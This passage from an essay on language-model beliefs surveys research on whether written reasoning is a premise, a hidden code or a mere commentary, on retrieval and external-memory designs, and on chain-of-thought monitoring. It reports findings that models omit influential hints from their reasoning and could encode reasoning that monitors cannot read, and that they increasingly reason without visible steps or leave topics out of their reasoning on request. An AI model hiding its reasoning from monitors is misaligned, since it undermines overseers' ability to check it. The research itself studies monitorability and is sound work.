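where ⊕ adds the new token to the end of the sequence. Nothing except S_k carries over from one step to the next. The key-value cache is no exception, because the program could recompute it from the tokens.

They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, but not every calculation behind them, and might use abbreviations that an outsider would misread.

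Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which come up in counting problems. The sequence starts with C₀ = 1 and continues by the rule

C_n = Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} C_i C_{n−1−i}.

After writing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, the program computes 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. It needs all five earlier numbers, but the list contains neither the multiplications nor the rule. Suppose the program instead adds 10 to everything it writes, so that the list reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from the earlier entries, applies the rule and adds 10 to the result. At the end it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42. This program works just as well, but a reader who took "24" at face value would be wrong, because it stands for 14.

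A state can therefore drive a computation without describing it. The state only has to contain what the next step needs, and many different computations could have led to it, whereas a description has to record what actually happened. Levy and colleagues suspect that one text may be unable to serve well as both, since the most efficient state might make no sense to a human reader.

This is a bigger problem for explanations than for beliefs. Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed is about the hotel, not the inference he draws from it. In the ordinary Catalan list, each entry means what it appears to mean and the program uses it accordingly, so the entries work as premises even though they explain nothing. Only the list with 10 added threatens the text-store proposal, and it shows that a code is possible, not that language models use one. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training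 on ordinary language may push models towards ordinary meanings, because a code would take extra computation or depart from the text the models learned from.

### What writing adds to a transformer

The whiteboard comparison exaggerates how much information a transformer loses. The vectors at earlier positions stay available, so the model can use results it never wrote down, as in the experiments with rows of dots. But information in these vectors only moves up through the layers. Layer 10 can use what earlier positions had computed by layer 9, but not what they computed at layer 11. Within a single pass, a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one can't be longer than the number of layers. When the model writes a token, that token enters at the first layer and the chain can continue.

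For example, suppose a ball is under one of three cups and somebody makes 100 swaps, each between two cups. The direct method is to follow the ball through each swap in turn. If each swap uses a layer, a model with 40 layers can't follow all 100 this way in one pass, though some problems, including this one, have shortcuts. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step needs only the latest position and the next swap.

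Levy and colleagues cite two 2024 proofs, by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, that writing intermediate tokens increases what a transformer can compute, at least in specific constructions. The proofs explain why a model might need to write its steps down. They don't show that a trained model reads those steps as we would, since a transformer could compute just as much with steps written in a cipher.

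### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

Researchers can distinguish the three possibilities by changing the reasoning and letting the model continue:

| Change to the reasoning | Premise | Code | Commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Answer may change | Answer may change | Answer stays |
| Insert a mistake | Answer tends to follow the mistake | Effect depends on the code | Answer stays |
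| Reword it, keeping the meaning | Answer stays | Answer may change | Answer stays |

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that used all three changes. Levy and colleagues list it among the studies in which models disregarded details of text they had written, as one would expect if the text were a commentary.

Lanham and colleagues found evidence against a hidden code in the wording of models' reasoning. They paraphrased the first part of a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. If the exact wording had carried a message, the paraphrase would have destroyed it. The model would have had to redo the lost work, and more paraphrased steps would not have brought it closer to its original answer. Instead, the model reached its original answer more often as it received more paraphrased steps, though the increase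 was somewhat less steep for the longest samples on two of the tasks. The researchers concluded that if the models were encoding anything, it was not an important source of their accuracy. A code that relied on which facts the model mentioned, rather than how it phrased them, could still survive a paraphrase.

Other evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning sometimes accompanies the answer without producing it. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) reports experiments that varied whether the final answer was visible in the prompt. The models' performance depended mainly on this, and much less on the reasoning text. They wrote coherent reasoning when the prompt showed the answer, but were poor at working out the answer from a chain of reasoning alone. However, the experiments used only one benchmark, and prompts don't normally include the answer.

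### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another test adds a hint to the question, pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A larger test, in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open models. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 88 per cent of these cases and in their final answer in about a third. They acknowledged it only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent.

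An omission shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but the sentences that do appear may still be premises. A hint might lead a model to notice a real point in favour of one option, write it down and rely on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends this possibility. It takes reasoning that failed the hint test, replaces it with three dots and checks the answer again:

F = 1 if the answer changes, and 0 if it stays the same.

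A score of 1 means that the text affected the answer, although it didn't mention the hint. The text was therefore more than commentary, but it could still have encoded information that its ordinary meaning doesn't convey.

Models also take illogical steps when they are given no hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, studied answers that relied on a plainly illogical step the model didn't acknowledge as illogical. If a step doesn't support the answer, the answer may well have come from somewhere else. The researchers asked models to assess their own reasoning in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step as clearly illogical in all 13 cases where a person had confirmed the error, and DeepSeek R1 did so in both of its cases. The researchers infer that the strongest models know when they are being illogical.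 But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also flagged a step in 40 of the 56 other cases, so its verdicts didn't distinguish the confirmed errors very well. A model that detects an error afterwards also may not have detected it while writing.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of individual sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

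The first test used the older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But this method can miss the importance of a plan, because even a good plan hasn't produced an answer yet.

Their alternative was to return to the point just before a sentence S, have the model write a different sentence T, and let it finish. They did this 100 times, ran 100 continuations that kept S, and compared the final answers. They left out cases where T meant much the same as S. The importance of S is then

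D(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)],

where p(a) is the share of runs without S that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share of runs with S that do. If the two sets of answers match, D is zero. If 80 per cent of runs without S end in "20" and the rest in "19", and the shares are the other way round with S, D is about 0.83. By this measure, the sentences that mattered most made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

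One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which gives 20. That is wrong, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In the thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually getting the problem right rose sharply. It then found that the number is 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. Forcing the model to answer immediately after the thirteenth sentence showed no gain in accuracy.

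They also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. In the binary problem, the decision to recheck "20" strongly affected the later sentence identifying the conflict between 20 and 19, which in turn affected the return to that conflict near the end. Someone reading the text as English would expect these links, which is good evidence that the sentences were premises. Across the 20 solutions, however, the blocking and resampling measures had an average correlation of only 0.20.

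A low resampling score means that the model can easily replace a sentence, but the model may still rely heavily on that sentence. For example, once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, it will probably calculate 419,430 again if someone removes the line where it first did so.

### Mazes solved with the wrong reasoning

Models that learned to write irrelevant steps provide striking evidence against reading the steps literally. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning in the training data came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the number of steps taken from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Each trace lists the cells A\* considered,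 with these values. A program can therefore check every step of a model's trace, which nobody can do for reasoning in English.

Some models trained on correct traces. Others trained on shuffled traces, where each maze came with its own correct path but the reasoning for a different maze. The table gives the percentage of new problems the models solved after training on 500,000 examples.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Mazes without loops | Caves made by a random walk |
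|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Shuffled | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 40.8 | 62.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Shuffled | 45.8 | 95.4 |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, but they solved about as many problems as the others, and sometimes many more. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not generally make the reasoning more accurate. In one model trained on correct traces, it raised accuracy on mazes of the training type from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

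In the shuffled data, the trace contained no information about the maze it came with, so learning to use it as a premise would not have improved the model's answers. The tokens probably helped as the rows of dots did, by giving the model extra positions at which to compute. The experiment therefore shows that intermediate text can improve answers even when its meaning plays no part. It doesn't show that most language models work this way, because their training text usually contains reasoning that fits the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on the same kinds of data, though, and the results were largely similar.

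They also judged the other models strictly. A single wrong step made a whole trace invalid, and they took any share of valid traces below 100 per cent as a sign that traces don't reliably go with correct answers. Of the correct answers that the loop-free model gave on its own type of maze, 97.7 per cent had a valid trace. An answer may still depend on a trace that contains a wrong step, just as a student who makes one slip in a long calculation and still gets the right answer has usually relied on the rest of the working.

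### Tasks that need written steps

If a task is too hard for a model to do in one pass, its written reasoning can't be only a commentary on a finished answer, because the model doesn't have one yet. DeepSeek V3, for example, failed on most systems of equations when it had to answer immediately.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tests which parts of the written reasoning affect performance on multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that builds up a solution from a table of smaller results. Removing every token that was neither a number nor a symbol had little effect. So the intermediate results seem to be premises, while words such as "therefore" contribute little. But when models learned to use a single special token in place of each written number, they did better at multiplying two five-digit numbers, though worse on dynamic programming problems with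 larger numbers. Models can evidently learn to use a code in place of written numbers if their training provides one.

Outsiders can also test whether reading the steps at face value helps them understand what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the written reasoning than with only the model's actions and final outputs. They also did better with models that reasoned for longer. If the reasoning were a private code, reading it as English shouldn't help. But it would help just as much if the reasoning accurately described how the model reached its answer without helping to produce it, so this evidence mainly counts against a private code. The evidence also applies only to the reasoning itself. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati,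 Stechly and colleagues, 2025) points out that some commercial models show users only a summary, which may have played no part in producing the answer.

Developers can strengthen the connection between reasoning and answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output:

I(C; A) = H(A) − H(A|C).

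H(A) is the uncertainty about the output A, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning C. The method made reasoning more informative in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. In models without that problem, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. Training therefore partly determines whether a model's written steps are premises, just as it partly determines whether the model accepts what its context says.

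### Repetition within a trace

Models repeat themselves when they reason. In the problem about binary digits, the model calculated 419,430 in one sentence, proposed checking it in a later one, and then confirmed it in another. Deleting any one of these sentences leaves the number elsewhere in the text.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Attention* that reasoning models can lose most of their cached reasoning with little loss of accuracy. Their program kept the cache entries for the prompt and discarded entries for the reasoning at random until the cache was about a quarter of its usual size. On 500 mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 87.4 per cent, compared with 93.9 per cent with the full cache. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning scored 91.0 per cent, compared with 92.2. When the program also discarded prompt entries at random, the scores fell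 to 45.9 and 75.9 per cent. The reasoning keeps restating what the model still needs, whereas the prompt states the question only once.

The cache also repeats information, because each group of attention heads has its own copy of every token. If there are eight copies, each with a three-quarters chance of being discarded, the chance of losing all eight is 0.75⁸, or about 10 per cent. If the fact appears three times in the reasoning, there are 24 copies, and the chance of losing them all is about 0.1 per cent. However, when Wang, Qiu and colleagues planted a fact in the text, models almost never retrieved it if only one head still had it, and almost always did if several had.

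Deletion tests therefore have the same weakness here as with facts that a document repeats, since deleting a sentence may make no difference only because other sentences state the same premise. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't fully deal with answers that have several sufficient causes. A better test would change every statement of a result in the same way and check whether the answer changes to match. This test would also suit the question about beliefs better. Clouseau doesn't acquire a second belief when he tells himself again that the hotel is closed, so if sentences in a trace are beliefs, those that state the same thing should count as one.

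### Hard problems without visible reasoning

Models need written reasoning less as they get better at working without it, and they are improving quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One of their tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models had solved.

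Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains one way to make such estimates. For each question, the researchers find out or estimate how long people take to solve it. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at different solving times t. With fitted constants a and b, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(a − b log t)}),

and the model's horizon is the time at which p is one half, which is t = e^{a/b}. As a check, they also measure difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that another model, o3-mini, needed in eight attempts at the question.

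OpenAI researchers studied where this ability comes from. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), they found that models reason better without written steps if their base model, the model before any assistant training, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

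where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models therefore seem to get better at unwritten reasoning as a side effect of getting better at predicting text, even if nobody trains them for it.

Some changes of architecture also reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. Each pass can then carry out a longer chain of dependent steps without writing any of them down.

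Written reasoning still matters for longer tasks. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but do so less reliably when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that requires long reasoning.

The same written step can therefore be a premise in one model and a commentary in its successor. Clouseau's inference takes two facts and no calculation, so a current model can probably make it in a single pass. The model may still rely on the sentence in its prompt about the closed hotel. But if it restates that sentence before giving its verdict, the restatement is more likely to be a commentary than an intermediate number in a long calculation is.

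## Do retrieval and external-memory networks combine a symbolic store with a neural processor?

A sentence in a model's context can affect every token that comes after it, so it is hard to show that the sentence has no effect. This is easier to show for a sentence outside the context. A company's files may hold millions of sentences, but only the few that a program retrieves can reach the network that generates the answer.

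This arrangement resembles an older picture of memory. Some of the models that Ramsey and colleagues describe as fitting common sense represent beliefs as sentence-like strings of symbols. In these models, a belief becomes active when the system moves it from long-term memory into the smaller memory of a central processor. Retrieval similarly moves a passage into the context, but the processor is a neural network. Whether the combination counts as a symbolic system depends partly on what the network does with the symbols it receives.

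### What "classical" means

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind is a "classical" system, not a connectionist network. They define classical systems by two properties. First, complex representations have parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. For example, "The hotel is closed and the train is cancelled" contains "The hotel is closed" as a part. Second, the system's processes respond to this structure. Their example is a machine that writes P on a tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. Given (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F), it writes A∨B∨C, because its rule depends only on the expression's form.

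They compare this machine with a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The network draws the same inference, but the "A&B" node doesn't contain the "A" node as a part. Swapping the labels also leaves the network's behavior unchanged, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the machine does.

Storing sentences isn't enough to make a hybrid classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn exclude any system that has symbolic expressions but whose operation doesn't depend on their structure. A hybrid that contains a network can still be classical, since they accept that a network can implement a classical machine.

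Propositional modularity asks for less than this. A store with one unstructured code for each proposition could hold separate beliefs without being classical.

### Five early designs

In 2014 Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook introduced Memory Networks, which keep each sentence of a story in its own slot. In their example, Joe picks up some milk, travels to the office and leaves the milk there. To answer "Where is the milk now?", the network makes two choices:

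o₁ = argmax_i s(x, m_i)

o₂ = argmax_i s([x, m_o₁], m_i)

Here x is the question, m_i is the sentence in slot i, and s is a learned score for how well a sentence fits. "Argmax" selects the slot with the highest score. The network picks "Joe left the milk", adds it to the question, then picks "Joe travelled to the office" and answers "office". Each step gives the processor only one sentence from the store.

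An all-or-nothing choice is awkward to train, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the choice as it was and so gives no hint about how to improve it. DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine, also from 2014, avoids this by reading every row of its memory at once:

r = Σ_i w(i) M(i).

M(i) is the vector in row i, and the weights w(i) are positive or zero and add up to one. This is the same kind of weighted average that attention computes. The network writes in a blended way too:

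M′(i) = M(i)(1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a,

where e controls how much to erase and a is the vector to add. If e is 1 and a row has a weight of 0.02, the row loses 2 per cent of its old content and gains 2 per cent of the new vector. Storing one item can therefore slightly alter the others, which a text file never does.

kNN-LM, which Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues published in 2020, stores a vector for each stretch of text in a large collection, together with the token that came next. When the model has to predict a token, the program finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one. It turns the tokens that followed them into a prediction p_kNN, in which nearer neighbours count for more, and mixes this with the network's own prediction:

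p(y) = λ p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y).

Suppose the neighbours of "The village hotel is" give "closed" a probability of 0.8, the network alone gives it 0.1, and the neighbours' weight, λ, is 0.25. The combined probability is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. One can calculate each entry's contribution exactly, but an entry records which word came next in one text, not a proposition.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in the same year, retrieves whole passages. In its original form, the model considers each passage z separately and adds up the results:

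p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x, z).

The first factor is the probability that z is the right passage for the question x, and the second is the probability of the answer y given that passage. Suppose the hotel passage has a probability of 0.6 and the train passage 0.4, and the model would answer "lying" with a probability of 0.9 given the first and 0.85 given the second. The total is 0.54 + 0.34 = 0.88, and the two terms show how much each passage contributes, which can't be read off from a prompt that contains both. But the model can't combine facts from different passages, because each run includes only one. For example, it can't connect a passage saying that the butler stayed at the Bellevue with another saying that the Bellevue is closed. Most programs now put the retrieved passages in one prompt, which lets the model combine them but loses the separate terms.

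RETRO, from DeepMind in 2022, gives the network special attention layers for retrieved text. The queries come from the text that the model is writing, and the keys K_R and values V_R come from the retrieved passages:

softmax(QK_Rᵀ/√d) V_R.

A search program either selects a passage or leaves it out, and the network then blends information from the selected passages. According to *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind matched the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by drawing on a store of 2 trillion tokens.

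### Picking one entry or blending two

Suppose a memory has a row (1, 0) for the closed hotel and a row (0, 1) for the cancelled train. If the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, the read vector is

0.98 × (1, 0) + 0.02 × (0, 1) = (0.98, 0.02).

This read vector is so close to the hotel row that the network can treat it as that row, and deleting the train row would change it only to (1, 0). With equal weights, the read vector is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither row, and deleting either row would change it a lot.

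A blend sometimes preserves the information it combines. In this example, a later layer could recover both facts, because each has its own coordinate. But if the rows held train departure times of 9 and 11 o'clock, an even blend would give 10, which is neither departure time. Real networks fall between these two cases, because the vectors for related entries partly overlap.

The rows remain separate in the memory however the network reads them, so a programmer can delete one and keep the other. But when a read weights two rows evenly, they are not causally separable, because both contribute to the result.

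Blending gets worse as a store grows. If one entry's score is g higher than the scores of the other N − 1 entries, which are all equal, softmax gives it a weight of

e^g / (e^g + N − 1).

With two entries, a weight of 0.98 requires a score gap g such that e^g = 49. With 1,000 entries and the same gap, the weight is 49/1,048, or less than 0.05. Mainen cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that softmax attention can't keep its selection sharp as the store grows.

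A hard read doesn't have this problem. Suppose the hotel entry scores 0.81 and the train entry 0.80, and the program passes only the top entry to the network. The train entry then contributes nothing to the verdict. If somebody deletes the hotel entry, the train entry takes its place and the verdict may stay the same. Alice's idle desire to send e-mail was a backup of the same kind. The program can also log what it retrieves, so we can tell which entry reached the network, which we couldn't learn by deleting sentences from a prompt. The log is less informative when the program passes several entries at once, as most programs do.

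### Moving facts out of the weights

In the designs so far, the network also learns facts in its weights, so deleting an entry may leave the answer unchanged. Some recent projects try to prevent this during training.

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes what researchers now call limited-memory language models. In the paper's example, a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the weights can hold the general knowledge that he had a mother and was born somewhere on some date. The date, the place and his mother's name go into a database, as entries such as "Napoleon, birth date → August 15th, 1769". These values appear in the training text, but the model isn't scored on predicting them, so training does little to make it memorise them. The model learns to write a lookup request that names the subject and the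 relation. A program then finds the closest match among 54.6 million entries and adds its value to the text.

A model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 on a test of factual accuracy in biographies. An ordinary model of the same size and training scored 14.0, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written request with a vector. When the model produces a special marker, the program uses the model's activations at that point to find the closest entry in the store and inserts its text. With a store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, a 360-million-parameter model answered difficult factual questions slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without such a store. On another test, most of the model's errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and it rarely misused a correct one.

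The search works better, but the entries are harder to interpret. A person can read "August 15th, 1769", but a date alone is not a proposition, and nobody can read the key that identifies it as the date of Napoleon's birth. Each entry links back to its source document, though, so an outsider can usually work out what it means.

It is less certain that the weights no longer hold the facts. When Feldman and colleagues stopped the 360-million-parameter model from using its store, its score on questions about obscure subjects fell from 46.5 to 13.5. But an ordinary model of that size scored 16.2, so the first model's weights may hold nearly as many of these facts as the ordinary model's do. A test of completing factual statements gives better evidence that the weights hold fewer facts, since the model scored 27.4 without its store and the ordinary model scored 46.3.

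### Deleting one fact from the store

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget some invented facts and keep others. They removed the relevant entries from the database without further training. By the benchmark's statistical test, the model then behaved like one that had never learned the deleted facts, and it retained the rest. A method that changed the weights damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep. This is good evidence of functional discreteness, although the test deleted groups of facts rather than single ones.

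In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) made 12,228 deletions, each removing an individual fact under all its listed names. They asked the model for each deleted fact with lookups on and with lookups off. They used Zhao and colleagues' database and several small ones designed to make forgetting difficult.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Still correct after deletion |
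|---|---|---|
| Original database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Small, one entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Small, facts under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Small, with similar entries that have other answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Small, with other entries that have the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11 per cent of the time, so nearly all the surviving answers came from neighbouring entries. For example, after the entry for the capital of the United States was deleted, the model answered "Washington, D.C." from an entry about the seat of the country's government. The 0.11 per cent may understate how often the weights store the deleted answer. In Raeesi and Roed's example, a switched-off lookup returns "unknown", and a model trained to rely on lookups may not then answer from memory.

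The answer about Washington is consistent with common sense, since a person who forgot which city is the capital but remembered where the government sits could give the same answer. More worryingly, with a different set of neighbours, the model answered "New York City", because the closest remaining entry named the country's largest city. The program returned the best available match even when it was poor, so deleting a true entry led to a false answer when the program should have answered "I don't know".

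Deleting an entry therefore mostly changes the matching answer, but similar entries can supply the answer again or replace it with a wrong one. Neither study changed one entry to a new value and then checked all the others. Raeesi and Roed also asked only about the deleted facts, so their results don't show whether other answers stayed the same.

### Stores made of vectors

In *KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024), each entry starts as a readable triple of a name, a property and a value. An encoder turns the name and property into a key vector and the value into a value vector. Every attention layer can then use these pairs alongside the tokens of the prompt:

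y = (Σ_m exp(u_m) ṽ_m + Σ_i exp(s_i) v_i) / (Σ_m exp(u_m) + Σ_i exp(s_i)).

Here m runs over the stored entries and i over the prompt's tokens, ṽ and v are their value vectors, and u and s are their scores. Entries can't attend to one another, so replacing one doesn't change the vectors of the others, unlike in an ordinary key-value cache. Their order also makes no difference. An 8-billion-parameter model could use more than 10,000 triples this way, and Wang and colleagues could see from the attention scores which ones it was using.

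The entries still affect one another's weights because the denominator includes all of them, so a new entry takes a little weight from the others and from the prompt. To keep a large store from taking too much weight from the prompt, KBLaM lowers every entry's score by the same amount, which depends on the number of entries. Because the reduction is equal, it doesn't help the model choose between entries. *AtlasKV* (2025) extends the method to collections with around a billion facts.

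DeepSeek's Engram goes further from anything a person could read. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, give the model large tables of vectors and let the last two or three tokens determine which rows it reads. After "Alexander the Great", for instance, a fixed formula called a hash turns the phrase into row numbers, and the program joins the vectors from those rows into one vector e. A gate then decides how much of it to use:

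α = σ(h·k/√d), output = αv.

The vector h represents the context so far, k and v are a key and a value computed from e, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The formula rescales h and k first. "Milky Way" retrieves the same rows whether the text is about galaxies or chocolate bars, but the gate can block the memory when it doesn't fit the context.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in a 27-billion-parameter model, it kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They warn that switching off part of a trained model can itself cause errors. Still, a gap this large suggests that the tables hold much of the model's factual knowledge, while reading comprehension depends mostly on the rest of the network.

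The division doesn't extend to single facts. Different phrases can lead to the same row, and *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) points out that they must then share one vector. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in such tables, each with about 16 million rows. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs, or about 625 for every row, though most never occur in real text. The model reads several tables at once, and two phrases rarely collide in all of them. A combination of rows therefore identifies each phrase, and each row may also serve other phrases. This resembles Network A, where "fur" shared its digits with "paws" and "fleas". The vectors also come from training, so the tables are part of the weights, with a fixed address system. *TF-Engram* (2026) likewise describes the table as part of the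 model's training and not simply an external database.

### Indexes and the Library Theorem

A store is useful only if the system can find what it needs. Mainen's Library Theorem compares two ways of searching. It treats a model's context as a page of limited size and counts how many pages the model has to read to find one item among N pages. Without an index, the worst case is N pages and the average for a random arrangement is (N + 1)/2. With an index in which each page points to b others, the most it takes is

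⌈log_b N⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million pages and b = 100, that is 4 reads, compared with an average of about 500,000. The advantage grows if the model adds to the store as it reasons. If it adds one page at each of 1,000 steps and searches the store every time, the total is at most 3,000 reads with an index and about 500,000 without one in the worst case.

The mathematics is standard in database theory. Mainen's contribution is to apply it to language models and test whether they benefit. GPT-4o-mini had to find one of 500 random codes spread over 50 pages. It typically read 21 pages without an index and one with it. When Mainen scrambled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94 to 58 per cent, which shows that the model was following the index and not just benefiting from a tidier prompt. GPT-5.4 needed only 5 reads without an index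 when the pages were in order, because it could repeatedly halve the range it had to search.

The model behaved differently when the pages held encyclopedia facts that it had probably seen in training. With a two-level index and 200 entries, its accuracy was 27 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for meaningless numbers with the same kind of index. In most of the encyclopedia trials, it read no pages and generated text from its own knowledge until it reached its limit of 100,000 tokens.

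Mainen concludes that familiar content leads the model to bypass the store. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model scored 100 per cent on the same 200 entries with a simpler, one-level index. The failure seems to require both familiar content and a longer procedure, and Mainen reports it only for GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. But it shows that a stored sentence can also go unused because the model never opens the page, whereas earlier experiments tested whether a model accepts a text it has read.

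Mainen recommends that language models build indexes, because that takes an understanding of the content, and that ordinary programs follow the indexes. Oskin (2026) uses a similar division in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. As parts of a long document leave the model's recent context, a program saves their keys and values and indexes their unusual words. When a question contains one of those words, the program puts the saved vectors back where attention can use them. With this method, two older models found a code hidden in a million tokens at least 99% of the time.

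Oskin also found that distant text usually has to share a word with the question for a model to find it. When a question only described the passage, models found it 95 per cent of the time near the front of the context and at most 16 per cent of the time from 32,000 tokens away. If Clouseau's notes said "The inn has shut", the system might not find that note when asked about the hotel. It would then act as if it had forgotten the note, even though the note was intact and readable.

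### The case for and against calling them classical

The stores that hold text have a good claim to be classical, because their sentences and records have parts and the program that copies, adds and deletes them works on exact symbols. Changing a retrieved sentence can change the answer, so the text is more than a label of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn describe. If the model writes its conclusion back into the store, a later step can retrieve it, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine writes on its tape. The lookup requests of limited-memory models also depend on structure to some extent, because each request has one field for the subject and another for the relation.

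Searching in these systems is less classical than storing. A classical lookup for the capital of the United States would return nothing unless a record had matching symbols. The fuzzy search that returned New York City compared overall similarity instead. In KBLaM, the readable triple has parts, but the encoder merges the name and the property into one key. After that, the model computes with the vectors, and the triple is closer to a label. Engram's memory contains no sentences.

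The strongest evidence against the classical description is that language models' inferences depend on content, whereas the tape machine writes P from P&Q whatever P and Q are about. GPT-4o-mini followed an index to numbers but ignored the same kind of index to familiar facts. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was less accurate with absurd passages even when they told it to rely only on the passage. A defender can reply that people also reason worse from premises they find absurd, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn nevertheless took the human mind to be classical. The network might contain a classical processor that other influences sometimes disturb. The experiments on matching tags, which showed that models keep track of who has which job, give this idea some support, but they cover only simple pairings and don't reveal a general rule like the one for P&Q.

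The best of these hybrids combine a classical store with a processor that nobody has shown to be classical. This is less of a problem for the text-store proposal than it would be for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they wanted to explain how thoughts combine, whereas Ramsey and colleagues asked whether there are separate states that can each be active or idle. A text store with a hard read comes closer to providing such states than anything in the weights or the key-value cache, at least until the sentence enters the network.

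## How do assistants and agents keep memories between conversations?

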